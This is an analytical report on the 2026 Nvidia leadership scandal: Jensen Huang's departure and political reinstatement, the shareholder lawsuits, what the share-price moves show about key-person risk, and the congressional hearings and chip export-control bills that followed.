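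Some of the outside support deserves less weight. *How did Jensen Huang return to Nvidia so quickly?* (Mathis, 2026) quotes Musk comparing Huang to Michael Jordan at his peak, and the investor Paul Graham saying that the technology industry has never been "more unanimous about anything". Nvidia has invested in many of the companies that buy its chips, so parts of the industry depend on Huang's willingness to make deals. Mathis also quotes David Goldman of CNN, who called some of those deals "questionable" and suggested that technology companies might be better off with a more conservative Nvidia. People who benefit from a chief executive's generosity will miss him, but their praise does not show that his generosity was good for shareholders.

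The directors could also say that they changed their decision because they had better information, as a careful board should. When they refused Huang on 17 November, they faced reports that he had been involved with a suspected Chinese asset, and they had no way to check classified intelligence. Six days later, people with access to that intelligence told them not to worry.

However, the officials who brought the information also wanted a particular result, and they had great power over Nvidia. The Commerce Department decides which Nvidia chips may go to China, the Treasury collects 25% of the value of the H200 shipments, and the Justice Department was investigating one of Nvidia's largest buyers in South-East Asia. The officials' advice may have been excellent, but Nvidia also had a reason to follow it regardless, because it would have to keep dealing with them.

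Trump also had money at stake. His financial disclosures put his Nvidia holdings at between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025, up from at most $1.3 million a year earlier. The White House says that outside institutions manage his investments with computer models that track indexes, and that neither he nor his family can direct them. That answers the charge that he picked the stock, but he would still gain if its price rose.

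The directors could have given in to political pressure without being disloyal. If they believed that Nvidia would lose export licences by defying Trump, taking Huang back could have been a sound way to protect shareholders. But they did not give this reason, which would have been embarrassing. They said that Huang was the right leader and that the government had resolved the security question.

The directors' decision to rehire Huang is easier to defend than its timing. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on experts chosen with reasonable care by or for the company. That description fits the outside lawyers investigating Huang, but not Trump and Vance, because they volunteered. The directors restored everything Huang had given up, although they could have kept Kress in charge until the lawyers reported, or made Huang chief executive again but left him off the board.

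AFP's *Nvidia scandal reveals cracks in US corporate governance* (2026) reports that the board first ordered a "thorough and independent" investigation, created the security committee and insisted that Huang would not return. The investigation and the committee continued after Huang was reinstated, so the board did not give in completely. Even Trump called for the investigation to continue.

### Altman, Easterbrook and other chief executives

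Boards seldom remove executives for misconduct. Exechange, which tracks executive departures, counted 47 misconduct exits among nearly 3,000, or about 1.6%. The true share is probably higher, because companies often don't say why an executive left.

It is even rarer for a chief executive who loses his job over a relationship to get it back. Madhani and Rugaber list Steve Easterbrook of McDonald's, Bernard Looney of BP and Brian Krzanich of Intel among those who lost their jobs this way, and none of them was reinstated.

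The closest precedent for Huang's return is Sam Altman's return to OpenAI. The board removed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days he had a deal to return. Both boards had reason to doubt their chief executive's openness, and both reversed themselves before a full investigation.

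Altman's staff, however, could have destroyed OpenAI by carrying out their threat, whereas Nvidia's board turned Huang down after his petition had been circulating for four days. The board changed its mind only after the government became heavily involved. Trump's claim to have been decisive is therefore credible, although the petition was still growing and the shares were still under pressure, which may also have influenced the board.

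OpenAI was also more cautious than Nvidia about the board seat. Altman returned as chief executive at once but did not become a director again until March 2024, after a law firm reviewed the events and concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. Most of the directors who had dismissed him had left by then. Nvidia gave Huang his seat back without waiting for its lawyers, though it kept its directors, which preserved some continuity.

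The McDonald's case shows the danger of deciding before the facts are known. When the board asked Easterbrook in 2019 about relationships with employees, he said there had been only the one it knew about. After a quick inquiry, the directors dismissed him on terms that let him keep a large severance package. A tip the following year led the company to evidence of three more relationships, some of it stored on its own email system, and it had to sue him to get the money back.

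Nvidia's directors took a bigger risk by relying on the same kind of assurance, because McDonald's had at least already removed Easterbrook, even if it misjudged his honesty. If Nvidia's investigators find that Huang was less candid than the directors believed on 23 November, the board will have to either dismiss him again, this time against the president's wishes, or explain why it will not.

### The shareholder lawsuits

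In a securities class action, investors claim that they overpaid for shares because the company hid bad news, and they seek compensation for their losses when the news came out.

On 18 November, a shareholder filed a derivative suit in federal court in California against Huang, Kress and current and former directors. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, and any money goes to the company. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the suit challenges Nvidia's public filings between 9 October 2025, when the New York Times wrote about Nvidia's alleged connection to Megaspeed, and 8 November 2026. It contrasts Nvidia's statement that it had found "no evidence of diversion" at Megaspeed with a US official's view that a data centre there looked suspicious. The shareholder wants governance reforms as well as damages.

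Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair* reports an allegation, also made in California, that Nvidia's directors and executives made $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring warning signs about the affair. The size of the sales proves little, because executives paid largely in shares sell them regularly, often under plans set up months in advance. The shareholder would need to show that particular people knew about the relationship when they sold or arranged to sell.

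An investor filed a derivative suit over the reinstatement in Delaware on 4 December. The investor argues that the directors gave in to Trump and should have waited for their own investigation, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia board sued by investor for rehiring Jensen Huang after affairs* (2026). In the complaint, the investor describes Trump as a president who, by his own account, knew little about the intelligence on Alice Huang and might withdraw his support. The investor also accuses Huang of breaching his duties by concealing the relationship, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia investor sues board for damage caused by rehiring Huang*.

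The directors have not publicly announced a finding that Jensen Huang lied to them, although the complaint says, "The board found that Jensen had lied to it for a year." Huang has admitted that he did not tell the board about the relationship, but the directors said on 23 November that they were satisfied with his candour.

A company's board normally decides whether the company sues, so the investor must show that an exception applies before a court will consider whether the directors did wrong. Delaware makes an exception if at least half the directors could not judge the matter impartially. Nvidia has 11 directors, so the investor must show this for six of them. Huang is an obvious one because the suit accuses him personally, so the investor needs five more.

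The complaint alleges that at least half the board cannot act independently of Huang, and cites the vote as evidence: "Each director's vote to reinstate him confirms that the board acts at his direction." The vote is weak evidence, because a fully independent director who thought Huang was worth the trouble would have voted the same way. The board's refusal of his offer on 17 November also counts against the allegation, since directors who took orders from Huang would have accepted the offer when he made it.

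The facts fit pressure from Trump much better than control by Huang, but Delaware's tests are mainly for directors who are too close to an executive or a dominant shareholder. The investor may have to argue that directors who were afraid of the government could not fairly judge their own decision to obey it. Trump's boast that he "convinced them" would help the investor show pressure, but persuading a board is lawful, and the directors can say they found him persuasive.

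A McDonald's case suggests that the Nvidia investor's suit will be hard to win. McDonald's shareholders also sued their company's directors, partly over the generous terms of Easterbrook's dismissal. In 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery threw out the claims against the directors, treating the dismissal as a business judgment. The Nvidia investor has stronger evidence, because a president telephoned Nvidia's board and none telephoned McDonald's, but faces the same presumption in the directors' favour.

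The Straits Times notes that the California class actions could cost Nvidia more. Money recovered in a derivative suit would go to the company, while Nvidia would have to pay investors in a class action settlement. The class action plaintiffs must prove that Nvidia knowingly or recklessly misled the market and that investors lost money as a result, but they do not need to show that any director lacked independence. On the day the Delaware suit was filed, Nvidia disclosed that senior managers had failed to report relationships as its policy required.

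## What the share price shows about Nvidia's dependence on Huang

Investors clearly wanted Huang in charge of Nvidia, but the share price cannot show how much of the company's value depends on him. The shares closed about 4% down on 12 November, the day Nvidia announced his resignation, and 31% up on 23 November, the day it announced his return. Treating each move as a measure of his worth would put it at about $180 billion on the first date and $940 billion on the second.

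### How investors measure key-person risk

Key-person risk is the harm a company would suffer if a particular person left. A share price reflects the profits investors expect, so they try to measure this risk by watching how the price moves when someone leaves or returns. Suppose the founder of a company with a billion shares at $100 each quits without warning, and the shares fall to $95. If investors learned nothing else that day, they valued the founder at $5 billion.

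Share prices also move with the market, so analysts subtract the move they would expect from the market alone. They often estimate this with beta, which is how far a share tends to move when the market moves 1%. Google Finance (2026) gave Nvidia a beta of 2.22 in October. If the market rises 1%, Nvidia would typically rise about 2.2%, and only the rest of its move needs another explanation.

The share price reaction also depends on what investors already expected. If they thought the founder had a 60% chance of leaving, the price fell before the announcement, and the drop afterward reflects only the remaining 40% of the harm. Economists therefore like to study executives who die suddenly, because nobody expects the news. Such deaths also rarely come with a lawsuit or an investigation, whereas Huang's departure and return came with both.

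### The price from October to December

| Date | Main news | Closing price | Change since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Record high | $239.24 | |
| 6 November | First reports of a romance | about $187 | −22% |
| 11 November | Three trading days after Huang's admission | about $174 | −7% |
| 12 November | Nvidia announces his resignation | about $166 | −4% |
| 13 November | Congress summons him | $162.85 | −2% |
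| 19 November | Results, the board's refusal and first report of an SEC investigation, all on the 17th | about $146 | −10% |
| 20 November | Report that the SEC is examining Nvidia's accounts | $125.53 | −14% |
| 23 November | Reinstatement | $164.50 | +31% |
| 4 December | Late filing | about $132 | −20% |

The approximate prices are calculated from reported percentages. For example, EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026) gives the close on 13 November and the falls over that day and week, which together give the closes on 12 and 6 November. The record is probably the highest closing price, since Google Finance lists a slightly higher peak of $243.37.

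Many headlines used prices from early in the day, which made the moves look larger. The Straits Times reported that Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 8.8% during trading on 9 November, after Huang's admission. Two days later, however, they were only about 7% below their level before the admission.

The gap was wider on 12 November. Nvidia was down 12% before trading began (The Bull, 2026, *Nvidia Stock Down 12% as Jensen Huang Resigns Today*) and 13% at the opening. The loss narrowed to just over 7% by mid-morning (Manfredi, 2026, *Nvidia Stock Plunges Over 7% as CEO Jensen Huang Resigns*) and about 4% by the close. *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) used the early price to put the week's loss at about $800 billion. The loss was $573 billion by Friday's close (Phillips, 2026, *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008*).

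On 23 November, Huamani and Madhani reported that Nvidia's shares had jumped 33% to $165.57 at the opening bell. That percentage implies a previous close near $124.50, about 48% below the record, but the actual close was $125.53, so the jump was nearer 32%. *Nvidia stock soars after Jensen Huang reinstated* (Bomey, 2026) reported that the shares were trading just above $158 five minutes after the opening, a gain of 26%. They finished at $164.50.

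Nvidia had 24.1 billion shares in October, so a gain of $38.97 a share added about $939 billion to its market value. *Nvidia stock surges 31% as Jensen Huang returns as CEO* (Hilotin, 2026) rounds this to nearly $1 trillion. At the share price five minutes after the opening, the gain was about $780 billion.

### Why the two days give such different answers

Expectations could explain part of the gap. Suppose investors thought Nvidia was worth $1 trillion more with Huang than without him. Its value should then rise or fall by $10 billion if they decide he is one percentage point more or less likely to run it.

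A gain of $939 billion on 23 November would mean that investors had given Huang only a 6% chance of returning. That is believable, since the board had refused him six days earlier. But a loss of $180 billion on 12 November would mean that investors lowered his chances by only 18 percentage points on the day Nvidia announced that he had gone. They would have had to be fairly sure already that he would leave, even though the board had expressed confidence in him on 8 November, or fairly hopeful that he would soon be back. A simpler explanation is that much of the later gain had causes other than Huang.

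Some of the gain was a recovery from three days earlier. Nvidia lost about $490 billion in market value on Friday 20 November, even though nothing had made Huang's return less likely and Trump was publicly calling for it. According to The New Statesman's *Nvidia shares fall 13% as SEC probes accounting practices* (2026), the shares were already down more than 6% that day when Reuters reported that Securities and Exchange Commission staff were examining Nvidia's accounts.

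Dina (2026), in *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008*, describes a reporting change that could interest the SEC. Nvidia used to report revenue by the customer's billing address, and revenue booked through Singapore had risen 70% to $104 billion. It then switched to reporting by the location of the customer's headquarters, and Singapore no longer appeared in the breakdown. The New York Times reported that Nvidia made the switch after the newspaper's October 2025 article on Megaspeed. Headquarters location may better indicate who is buying, but an investor worried about chip diversion would have wanted both figures. The investigation is at an early stage and may not lead to charges.

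Phillips writes that Nvidia's shares fell 81% in the year after it disclosed an SEC accounting inquiry in February 2002, and that the SEC closed the case without a fine. The dot-com crash surely caused much of that fall, but Huang was chief executive throughout and his presence did not prevent it.

Investors received other news on 23 November besides Huang's return. Trump said that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, and that the administration had assured Nvidia there were no national security concerns about his return. The president had also just shown how far he would go to support Nvidia. Commentators on a CNBC programme debated whether this amounted to a "presidential put", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23* (2026). A put is a contract that lets an investor sell at a guaranteed price, so the phrase refers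 to the belief that the president will step in if AI shares fall too far. Investors could value that protection highly even if they cared little who ran the company.

The wider market also rose that day. The S&P 500 index of large US companies gained 4.3%, and Nvidia's beta of 2.22 implies an expected gain of about 9.5%. Subtracting that from Nvidia's rise leaves about $650 billion. This probably subtracts too much, because Nvidia is a large part of the index and its news helped to lift other AI shares. The gain specific to Nvidia was therefore probably between $650 billion and $939 billion, but this range doesn't separate the effect of Huang's return from that of the president's support.

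### Nvidia was falling before the affair was public

Nvidia lost about $2.7 trillion of market value between its record and 20 November. Almost half of that, about $1.3 trillion, had gone by the close on 6 November, two days before Huang admitted anything. The espionage allegation of 29 October may have caused some of the early loss, but on 15 October, two weeks before it, the shares were already down 9%.

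AI shares in general were falling. On 5 November, the day before newspapers reported a romance, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%. The Straits Times names two worries unrelated to Huang: how companies would pay for new data centres, and opposition from Democrats, who had just won control of Congress. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies, lost about a quarter of its value over October and November.

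Nvidia's own forecast may have added to the fall. On 17 November Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% in a year, but it expected to keep only 71–72% of its revenue after production costs in the next quarter, down from about 75%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). In *Nvidia's Worst Losing Streak Since 2008 Now Has an SEC Problem*, South (2026) also lists a subpoena from California among that week's bad news.

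### Signs of a real Huang effect

The scandal hurt Nvidia in particular. On 12 November the Nasdaq and the Philadelphia chip index recovered their early losses by midday while Nvidia stayed down, according to The New Indian Express' *Markets whiplashed as Huang quits Nvidia* (2026). Over that week Nvidia fell 12.75% and the S&P 500 rose 2.5%. But more than half of Nvidia's loss came before Huang resigned, when investors were reacting to the scandal as well as to the chance of losing him. Investigations and tighter export rules would threaten Nvidia's profits whoever was in charge.

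The share price of Nvidia's rival AMD is better evidence. After the resignation, CNBC's Investing Club said it planned to buy AMD shares, partly because AMD might win customers from Nvidia, EconoTimes reported. On the afternoon of 23 November, 24/7 Wall St. showed AMD down about 5% while Nvidia rose sharply. A general recovery in AI shares should have lifted both. The difference suggests that investors thought Nvidia would compete better under Huang, or that Trump would favour it over its rivals.

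Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% on 4 December, the day of the late filing, to almost 45% below their record, according to Inquisitr. That put them at about $132, so they had lost roughly four-fifths of their 23 November gain in under two weeks, with Huang back at work. His return did not remove the problems that had been pushing the shares down.

### Who could run Nvidia without him?

Huang is the only chief executive Nvidia has had, and the company has not named a successor. About 60 people report directly to him, while many chief executives have around ten direct reports. He has long argued that this spreads information quickly because there are fewer managers between him and the work. He defended the arrangement when Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, questioned him about it.

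The arrangement helps with succession in one way, because dozens of executives hear Huang's reasoning first-hand. But it also leaves him to settle disagreements that a deputy would settle at other companies, so nobody else gets much practice at running the whole company. A board choosing among 60 specialists would have little evidence of who could do it.

A prepared succession can limit the fall in a company's share price when a famous chief executive leaves. Apple's shares fell less than 1% the day after Steve Jobs resigned in August 2011. Jobs was at least as famous as Huang, but Tim Cook had already run Apple during Jobs's medical leave and took over at once. At Nvidia, Colette Kress temporarily replaced Huang while keeping her finance job. The investment strategist Charu Chanana said that an abrupt exit without a credible succession plan could make investors reassess "how much of Nvidia's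 future depends on Huang personally".

They could have done so earlier, since the lack of a successor was already known in October, when Google Finance listed recent ratings from 33 analysts, all of whom recommended buying the shares. In late November S&P Global Ratings said it might lower Nvidia's credit rating because Huang's departure and return had exposed weaknesses in management and board oversight. This warning is more useful than the share price because it identifies a problem that his return did not solve.

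Kress's eleven days in charge provide almost no evidence of how Nvidia would do without Huang. The record results she announced were for a quarter that ended on 25 October, while he was still chief executive. Nvidia plans its chips years ahead, so a worse leader might not damage sales until 2028 or later. Losing Huang's political connections could hurt the company sooner. He Weiwen, a Chinese trade expert quoted in *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* (Ma, 2026), argued that losing Huang could make it harder for Nvidia to balance Washington's demands against its interests in China. Ma writes for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, but Trump's efforts to get Huang reinstated support the view that Huang's connections are valuable.

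### Could trouble at Nvidia spread?

AI developers buy Nvidia's chips or rent them from cloud companies. If the next generation arrived a year late, many developers would have to train models on older chips, which would cost more and take longer. Switching to Google's or AMD's chips would also take time, because engineers have written a lot of software for Nvidia's.

Trouble at Nvidia could spread faster through its financing than through a shortage of chips. Nvidia invests in companies that buy from it. Suppose it puts $1 billion into a data centre company, and banks, reassured by its support, lend that company another $4 billion to buy servers. If Nvidia stops investing, the banks may stop lending too, which would eliminate $5 billion of orders. Nvidia's supply commitments had also reached $390 billion by October, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier, so a fall in demand would leave Nvidia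 or its suppliers with a very large bill.

Investors seem to believe in some of these links. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, and Dell, which builds servers around them, both rose more than 20% on 23 November. Bomey writes that the scandal and Huang's exit contributed to a drop in technology shares that left the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq in a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10% from a peak. This account fits the second week of the crisis better than the first, when both indexes rose.

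Sceptics can point out that a lower share price does not reduce Nvidia's cash. The company made $65.3 billion in profit in the quarter to October and does not need to sell shares to pay its engineers or invest in customers. Demand for its chips did not depend on Huang's private life. Sales to smaller AI cloud companies, industry and other businesses nearly tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion.

The effect on household spending would probably be modest. Economists often estimate that people spend a few cents less a year for each dollar their shares lose. At three cents, a $2.7 trillion loss would cut spending by about $80 billion, or roughly a quarter of 1% of the US economy. The actual cut would be smaller because foreigners own some of the shares. A collapse in data centre construction would do far more damage, but that would require a loss of confidence in AI's profits, not just in Nvidia's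 chief executive.

Information Age warns that Nvidia's sales "may grind to a halt" if it has to guarantee that no chips reach China. The warning looks exaggerated for direct sales, since Nvidia already assumes no revenue from data centre chips in China in its $130 billion forecast for the next quarter. Sales through South-East Asia are harder to judge because some of the final users may be Chinese.

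Errors in Nvidia's accounts would be more dangerous than Huang's absence or the loss of Chinese sales, because lenders and investors across the industry use Nvidia's results to judge demand for AI. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm DA Davidson, thought the late filing was probably unimportant, but said investors would worry more if Nvidia had to correct earlier results. Nvidia says it has found no such errors.

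## What Congress is investigating and proposing

Congress questioned Huang under oath twice in the first week of December 2026, and its leaders agreed to add three chip-control bills to the annual defence bill. Lawmakers can compel testimony and change the law, but they cannot decide whether anyone in the affair committed a crime. The bills would have stopped only part of what Megaspeed allegedly did.

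### What a congressional inquiry can establish

Committees investigate so that Congress can write laws and oversee the government. In 1957 the Supreme Court wrote that Congress is not "a law enforcement or trial agency". A committee can publish what it learns and can issue a subpoena, which is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Lying to a committee is a crime. But if a witness defies a subpoena, Congress usually has to ask the Justice Department to prosecute, and the department can refuse.

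These powers are good for establishing who told whom, and when. For example, a committee could demand the 2025 emails that might show when Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told Huang about the block on sales to Megaspeed. They are much less useful for determining whether Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, because the best evidence is classified and a subpoena has no force over a foreign citizen who stays abroad.

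Congress can also damage a criminal case. In 1987, lawmakers gave Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, immunity in return for his testimony. A jury later convicted him, but an appeals court set the verdict aside because his televised testimony might have influenced the trial witnesses. Prosecutors investigating Megaspeed therefore have reason to want a say in whom the committees call and on what terms.

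### Who asked for what

Three Republican House committee chairmen made the first request: John Moolenaar of the select committee on China, Brian Mast of Foreign Affairs and Rick Crawford of Intelligence. They wrote to Jensen Huang on 4 November, before newspapers reported a romance, to ask about his dealings with Alice Huang and Nvidia's protection against foreign spying. They gave him a week to reply and proposed a closed-door briefing on 18 November, according to EconoTimes' *House Chairs Ask Nvidia CEO to Brief Them* (2026). Their announcement, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026), called Alice Huang "a publicly reported Chinese intelligence asset", a phrase that refers only to newspaper reports, not to an official finding.

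The House Foreign Affairs Committee handles export-control bills. The China committee can investigate and make recommendations, but cannot send a bill to the House floor itself. The Intelligence Committee oversees the spy agencies and can see classified information that most members of Congress cannot.

On 12 November, the day Nvidia announced Huang's resignation, the chairmen wrote again. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026) shows that they now also wanted to hear from Teter and Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department. Three days earlier, the New York Times had reported that Teter contacted the agents investigating Megaspeed. The chairmen's inquiry, which began with possible espionage, now also covered whether Nvidia had interfered with an investigation.

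Other committees soon followed. On 13 November, ABC News' *House and Senate Republicans call on Howard Lutnick, Jensen Huang to testify* (2026) reported that Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls, had asked Jensen Huang and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify in public. Five days later Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, requested briefings from Nvidia and the Commerce Department. His letter to Nvidia, quoted in the committee's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce*, questioned "the robustness and efficacy of the company's security controls".

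Democrats concentrated on the administration. Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks asked Lutnick for records of Nvidia's contacts with the officials investigating Megaspeed and for written answers by 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats also sought answers from Trump, according to their *House Democrats Demand Answers from Trump on NVIDIA* (2026). As the minority party, House Democrats could request this information but could not issue subpoenas on their own.

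#### The missing committee

Crawford had signed both letters, but his Intelligence Committee did not take part when Huang gave his transcribed interview on 1 December. The committee's senior Democrat, Jim Himes, said leaving it out might delay getting to the truth, according to Semblen's *Huang questioned by House committees after reinstatement*. The coverage Semblen collected included no reason for the decision.

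The members best placed to compare Huang's answers with US intelligence were not in the room. If he had misremembered a date that an intercepted message could correct, his questioners might not have known. Their absence may have an innocent explanation. The other two committees published the transcript three days later, and members who have read classified files find it hard to ask about them on a public record.

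Huang also met a Democrat from the Intelligence Committee that week, which angered a Republican chairman, according to the headline of a video report in CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*. A private meeting is a poor substitute for an interview because the witness doesn't have to be under oath and there may be no transcript.

### The Senate hearing of 3 December

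Huang had already declined to appear at a Banking Committee public hearing on AI in June, and Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that Americans deserved "answers in a public forum", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify* (2026). In December he testified publicly about the scandal for the first time, answering questions for nearly four hours.

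Scott and Warren agreed on the danger but disagreed about who was to blame. Scott told Huang that he could join "the cleanup crew or the coverup crew" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He also demanded that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter, however marginal, which was a sensible precaution because Huang had told the House that he routinely deletes messages. Warren accused Huang of lying repeatedly to justify his sales to China, but also wanted to know "why our government let him do that".

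#### Chips and customers

Huang conceded that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, but defended his own customers. He had "great confidence" that they did not send chips there and did not believe that Megaspeed had done so, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. In his opening statement he said that, to his knowledge, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought "was diverting or would divert" them to China. This claim covers only what Nvidia believed at the time of sale, so it could be true even if Megaspeed had diverted chips to China.

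*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) describes how Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked Huang about companies that rent out computing power, possibly to users linked to China's military. Huang replied that such users were not his customers, and that "knowing your end users is a real problem". Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked about firms affiliated with restricted companies. Huang said Nvidia was still investigating businesses linked to Megaspeed, some of which it had learned about from recent news reports. Nvidia had said in November that claims of diversion had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked", which is hard to believe because its investigation had missed some of the companies.

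Britt also asked Huang why he wanted to sell any AI chips to a country he accepted was a threat. Huang answered that older American technology should compete abroad if the government permits it. Britt called this "totally unacceptable" and suggested that Huang's mistakes came from arrogance rather than naivety.

#### What the senators learned

Warren asked Jensen Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling. "Not that I recall," he said, adding that, as far as he knew, law enforcement had not asked him to preserve or hand over records. If he is right, the government told Nvidia's board that it had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang before investigators had asked him about the central allegation against his customer.

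His answer may reflect how little he knew about the case. Commerce Department agents had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, so investigators had contacted the company even if they had not contacted him. Investigators also often question the most senior person last, after they have read the documents and can check his answers against them.

Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, asked whether Jensen Huang had misled Nvidia's directors. Huang replied, "I did not volunteer my affairs," and said the board had not asked him directly about the relationships until recently. This is a weak defence, because Nvidia's code required him to report a conflict of interest without being asked. The directors' failure to ask sooner also reflects badly on them, since newspapers had linked him to Alice Huang in October 2025. Ricketts told him "I don't believe a single word that you say"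 and called for the board members to be subpoenaed.

Huang also disclosed that Trump had called him twice during his eleven days out of the job. He said that Vice President JD Vance, in offering to help with the directors, had proposed making administration officials available to reassure them. Subpoenaed directors could say which officials they heard from and what those officials told them.

Nvidia said afterwards that Huang had made clear its "compliance with export control laws". But he could hardly prove that compliance while the company was still investigating who its customers' affiliates were.

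#### The next witness

The committee finished by authorising a subpoena for Lutnick in case he failed to appear on 17 December. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, said Lutnick had indicated he would not come, and that this had led to "two more holds". A hold is a senator's warning that he will object to a quick vote, in this case on Commerce Department nominees. The same day, Lutnick wrote on social media that he would attend.

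Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may be a more important witness than Huang on what the government did. Semblen reports that in mid-November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department and others had for months supported putting Megaspeed on the export blacklist, but that "Commerce has the pen". Commerce listed the company ten days later. Senators will presumably ask Lutnick why it didn't act sooner.

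### The bills in the defence package

The National Defense Authorization Act sets US military policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so members try to attach bills that might not get a vote of their own. For example, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a forestry act and a water projects act.

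Lawmakers were already trying to add the chip bills to the defense bill in July 2026, more than three months before the espionage allegation (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The affair therefore did not create the bills, though it probably made them harder to oppose. Tim Scott first backed them on the day of Huang's hearing (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026), giving the last approval they needed to join the package (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Both chambers still had to pass the combined bill, and the president had to sign it.

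#### The AI Overwatch Act

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, has championed this bill in the Senate. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

The sales ban would not have affected Megaspeed, which bought its chips for delivery to Malaysia. It would also change little now, since the administration already refuses to license Blackwell for China. It would mainly stop the president from reversing that policy, as Trump nearly did in 2025.

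The rental provision is more relevant to the case. Megaspeed recorded a $1.52 billion order for Blackwell systems to run for an Alibaba subsidiary. A law against such rentals could have stopped that deal if officials had known who the customer was. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule already covers many large rentals, but the department can change its own rules without asking for public comment, whereas only Congress can repeal a statute.

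The 30-day window would give Congress less power to block a sale than it appears to. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by its own vote alone. It has to pass a measure and send it to the president, who can veto it. Congress has had a similar power over large arms sales since the 1970s and has never used it to block one. If the window had existed when Trump approved H200 sales, Congress would probably have needed a two-thirds vote in each chamber to stop him. But the debate would have been public, and officials would have had to defend the sales before they happened.

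Nvidia objects, as Huang usually does, that China will buy or build something else. The 18-month limit partly accommodates him, because Blackwell will be an older generation by mid-2028 and he could then make the same case for it that he made for the H200.

#### The Chip Security Act

Under this bill, the Commerce Department would have to make rules for tracking advanced AI chips after export, either by checking their location or by monitoring inventories. One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted computer. A computer in Singapore, for example, sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer, using a secret key built into it. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip in Johor, just across the strait, could reply within a few milliseconds, while one in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38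 for the round trip.

A fast response therefore shows that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may only reflect network congestion. A server in a crate cannot respond at all, so the check could not have distinguished the Nvidia equipment that a US official found still in boxes in Johor in September 2024 from equipment about to be smuggled. Still, if thousands of chips had not responded for a few months, investigators would have had good reason to go back.

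Of the three bills, this one would have done the most to detect chip diversion. It might also have helped Nvidia in 2025, when its staff could not complete a physical check at a Malaysian site. But it would not have revealed a hidden Chinese owner or an Alibaba engineer logging in from China, because in both cases the chips would be where the buyer had said.

Nvidia has moved towards this idea. On 30 November it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Huang warned senators that some customers and countries might not accept it. This objection is serious, since a Malaysian operator may not want an American company monitoring its machines and could buy from Huawei instead. Nvidia has previously argued that remote "kill switches" in chips would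 help hackers, but that argument is weaker against this bill because a system can report where a chip is without being able to turn it off.

Earlier in 2026, Banks and Warren asked the Commerce Department to suspend export licences for Nvidia chips going to China and its intermediaries. Nvidia replied that existing enforcement was "rigorous and effective", according to Tom's Hardware. Huang's concession about smuggling makes that claim harder to defend.

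#### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. An earlier version banned companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened it to allow servicing with US permission.

The proposal to restrict chipmaking machines has no connection to Megaspeed, but responds to Jensen Huang's main argument, that China would make its own chips if it could not buy American ones. If he is right, a government that blocks chip sales has reason to restrict the machines too. ASML, a Dutch company that played no part in the affair, would bear much of the cost, because it expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Beijing has called the chip measures a threat to global supply chains.

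#### Checking who the customer is

The allegations about Megaspeed depend largely on who owned it, who paid it and who used its machines. Location checks would not reveal any of this. A know-your-customer rule like the one banks follow could require a seller to identify a buyer's real owners and the source of a very large deposit.

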